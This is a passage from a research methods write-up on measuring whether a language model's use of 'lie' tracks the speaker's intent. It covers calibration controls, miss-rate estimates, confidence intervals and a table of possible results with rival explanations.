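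Small amounts of training can also have unexpected effects. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human-written and AI-written news texts to a model's training data. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but systematically misjudged chat messages. A control model trained on office stories might likewise use "lie" in the new way in workplace contexts and in the old way elsewhere.

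Controls of different strengths would help, for example ones made by labeling 25%, 50% or 100% of honest mistakes as lies in training. The weakest control that the test detects shows how large a mismatch has to be for the test to detect it. The number of controls limits how precisely the miss rate can be estimated. If the test detects 20 out of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a test with that miss rate would detect all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

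### Reading the results

The controls also show how small *D* must be to count as "near zero". Suppose *D* is about 6 bits in ordinary models and below 1 bit in controls that ignore intent. With 100 stories and a standard deviation of 4 bits across stories, the standard error is 0.4 bits. A measured *D* of 0.2 bits then has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 1.0, which clearly separates it from ordinary models. If the interval ran from −3 to 5, the test would need more stories.

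The researcher should also look at individual stories, because a model with a *D* of 7 in half of the stories and 0 in the other half has the same mean as one with 3.5 in all of them. The table assumes that the model's stated concept requires an intention to mislead, except in the last row.

| Result | Simplest reading | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| *D* is large | The model's use of "lie" agrees with its definition on this point | Association remains in the stories; the model is imitating how other people write |
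| *D* is near zero, and the check with "lie" and "fact" shows a large difference | The model's use of "lie" ignores what the speaker knew | The model did not work out who knew what; it treats "mistake" as a fair description of a lie that someone regrets |
| *D* is near zero, and so is the check | None | The measurement is too crude, or the probe is at the wrong layer |
| *D* is large for the probe but not for surprisal | The model represents the distinction but does not use it to choose the word | The probe responds to what the speaker knew and not to how well the word fits |
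| *D* is large for surprisal but not for the probe | The probe misses something that affects the output | The shared signal for ill-fitting words does not extend to "lie" |
| *D* varies widely between stories | The model has no settled concept of a lie | Some stories are unclear; the model follows a rule that the researcher has not thought of |
| The stated concept includes honest mistakes, but *D* is large | The model's use of "lie" is narrower than its definition | The model defined the word carelessly; association remains in the stories |
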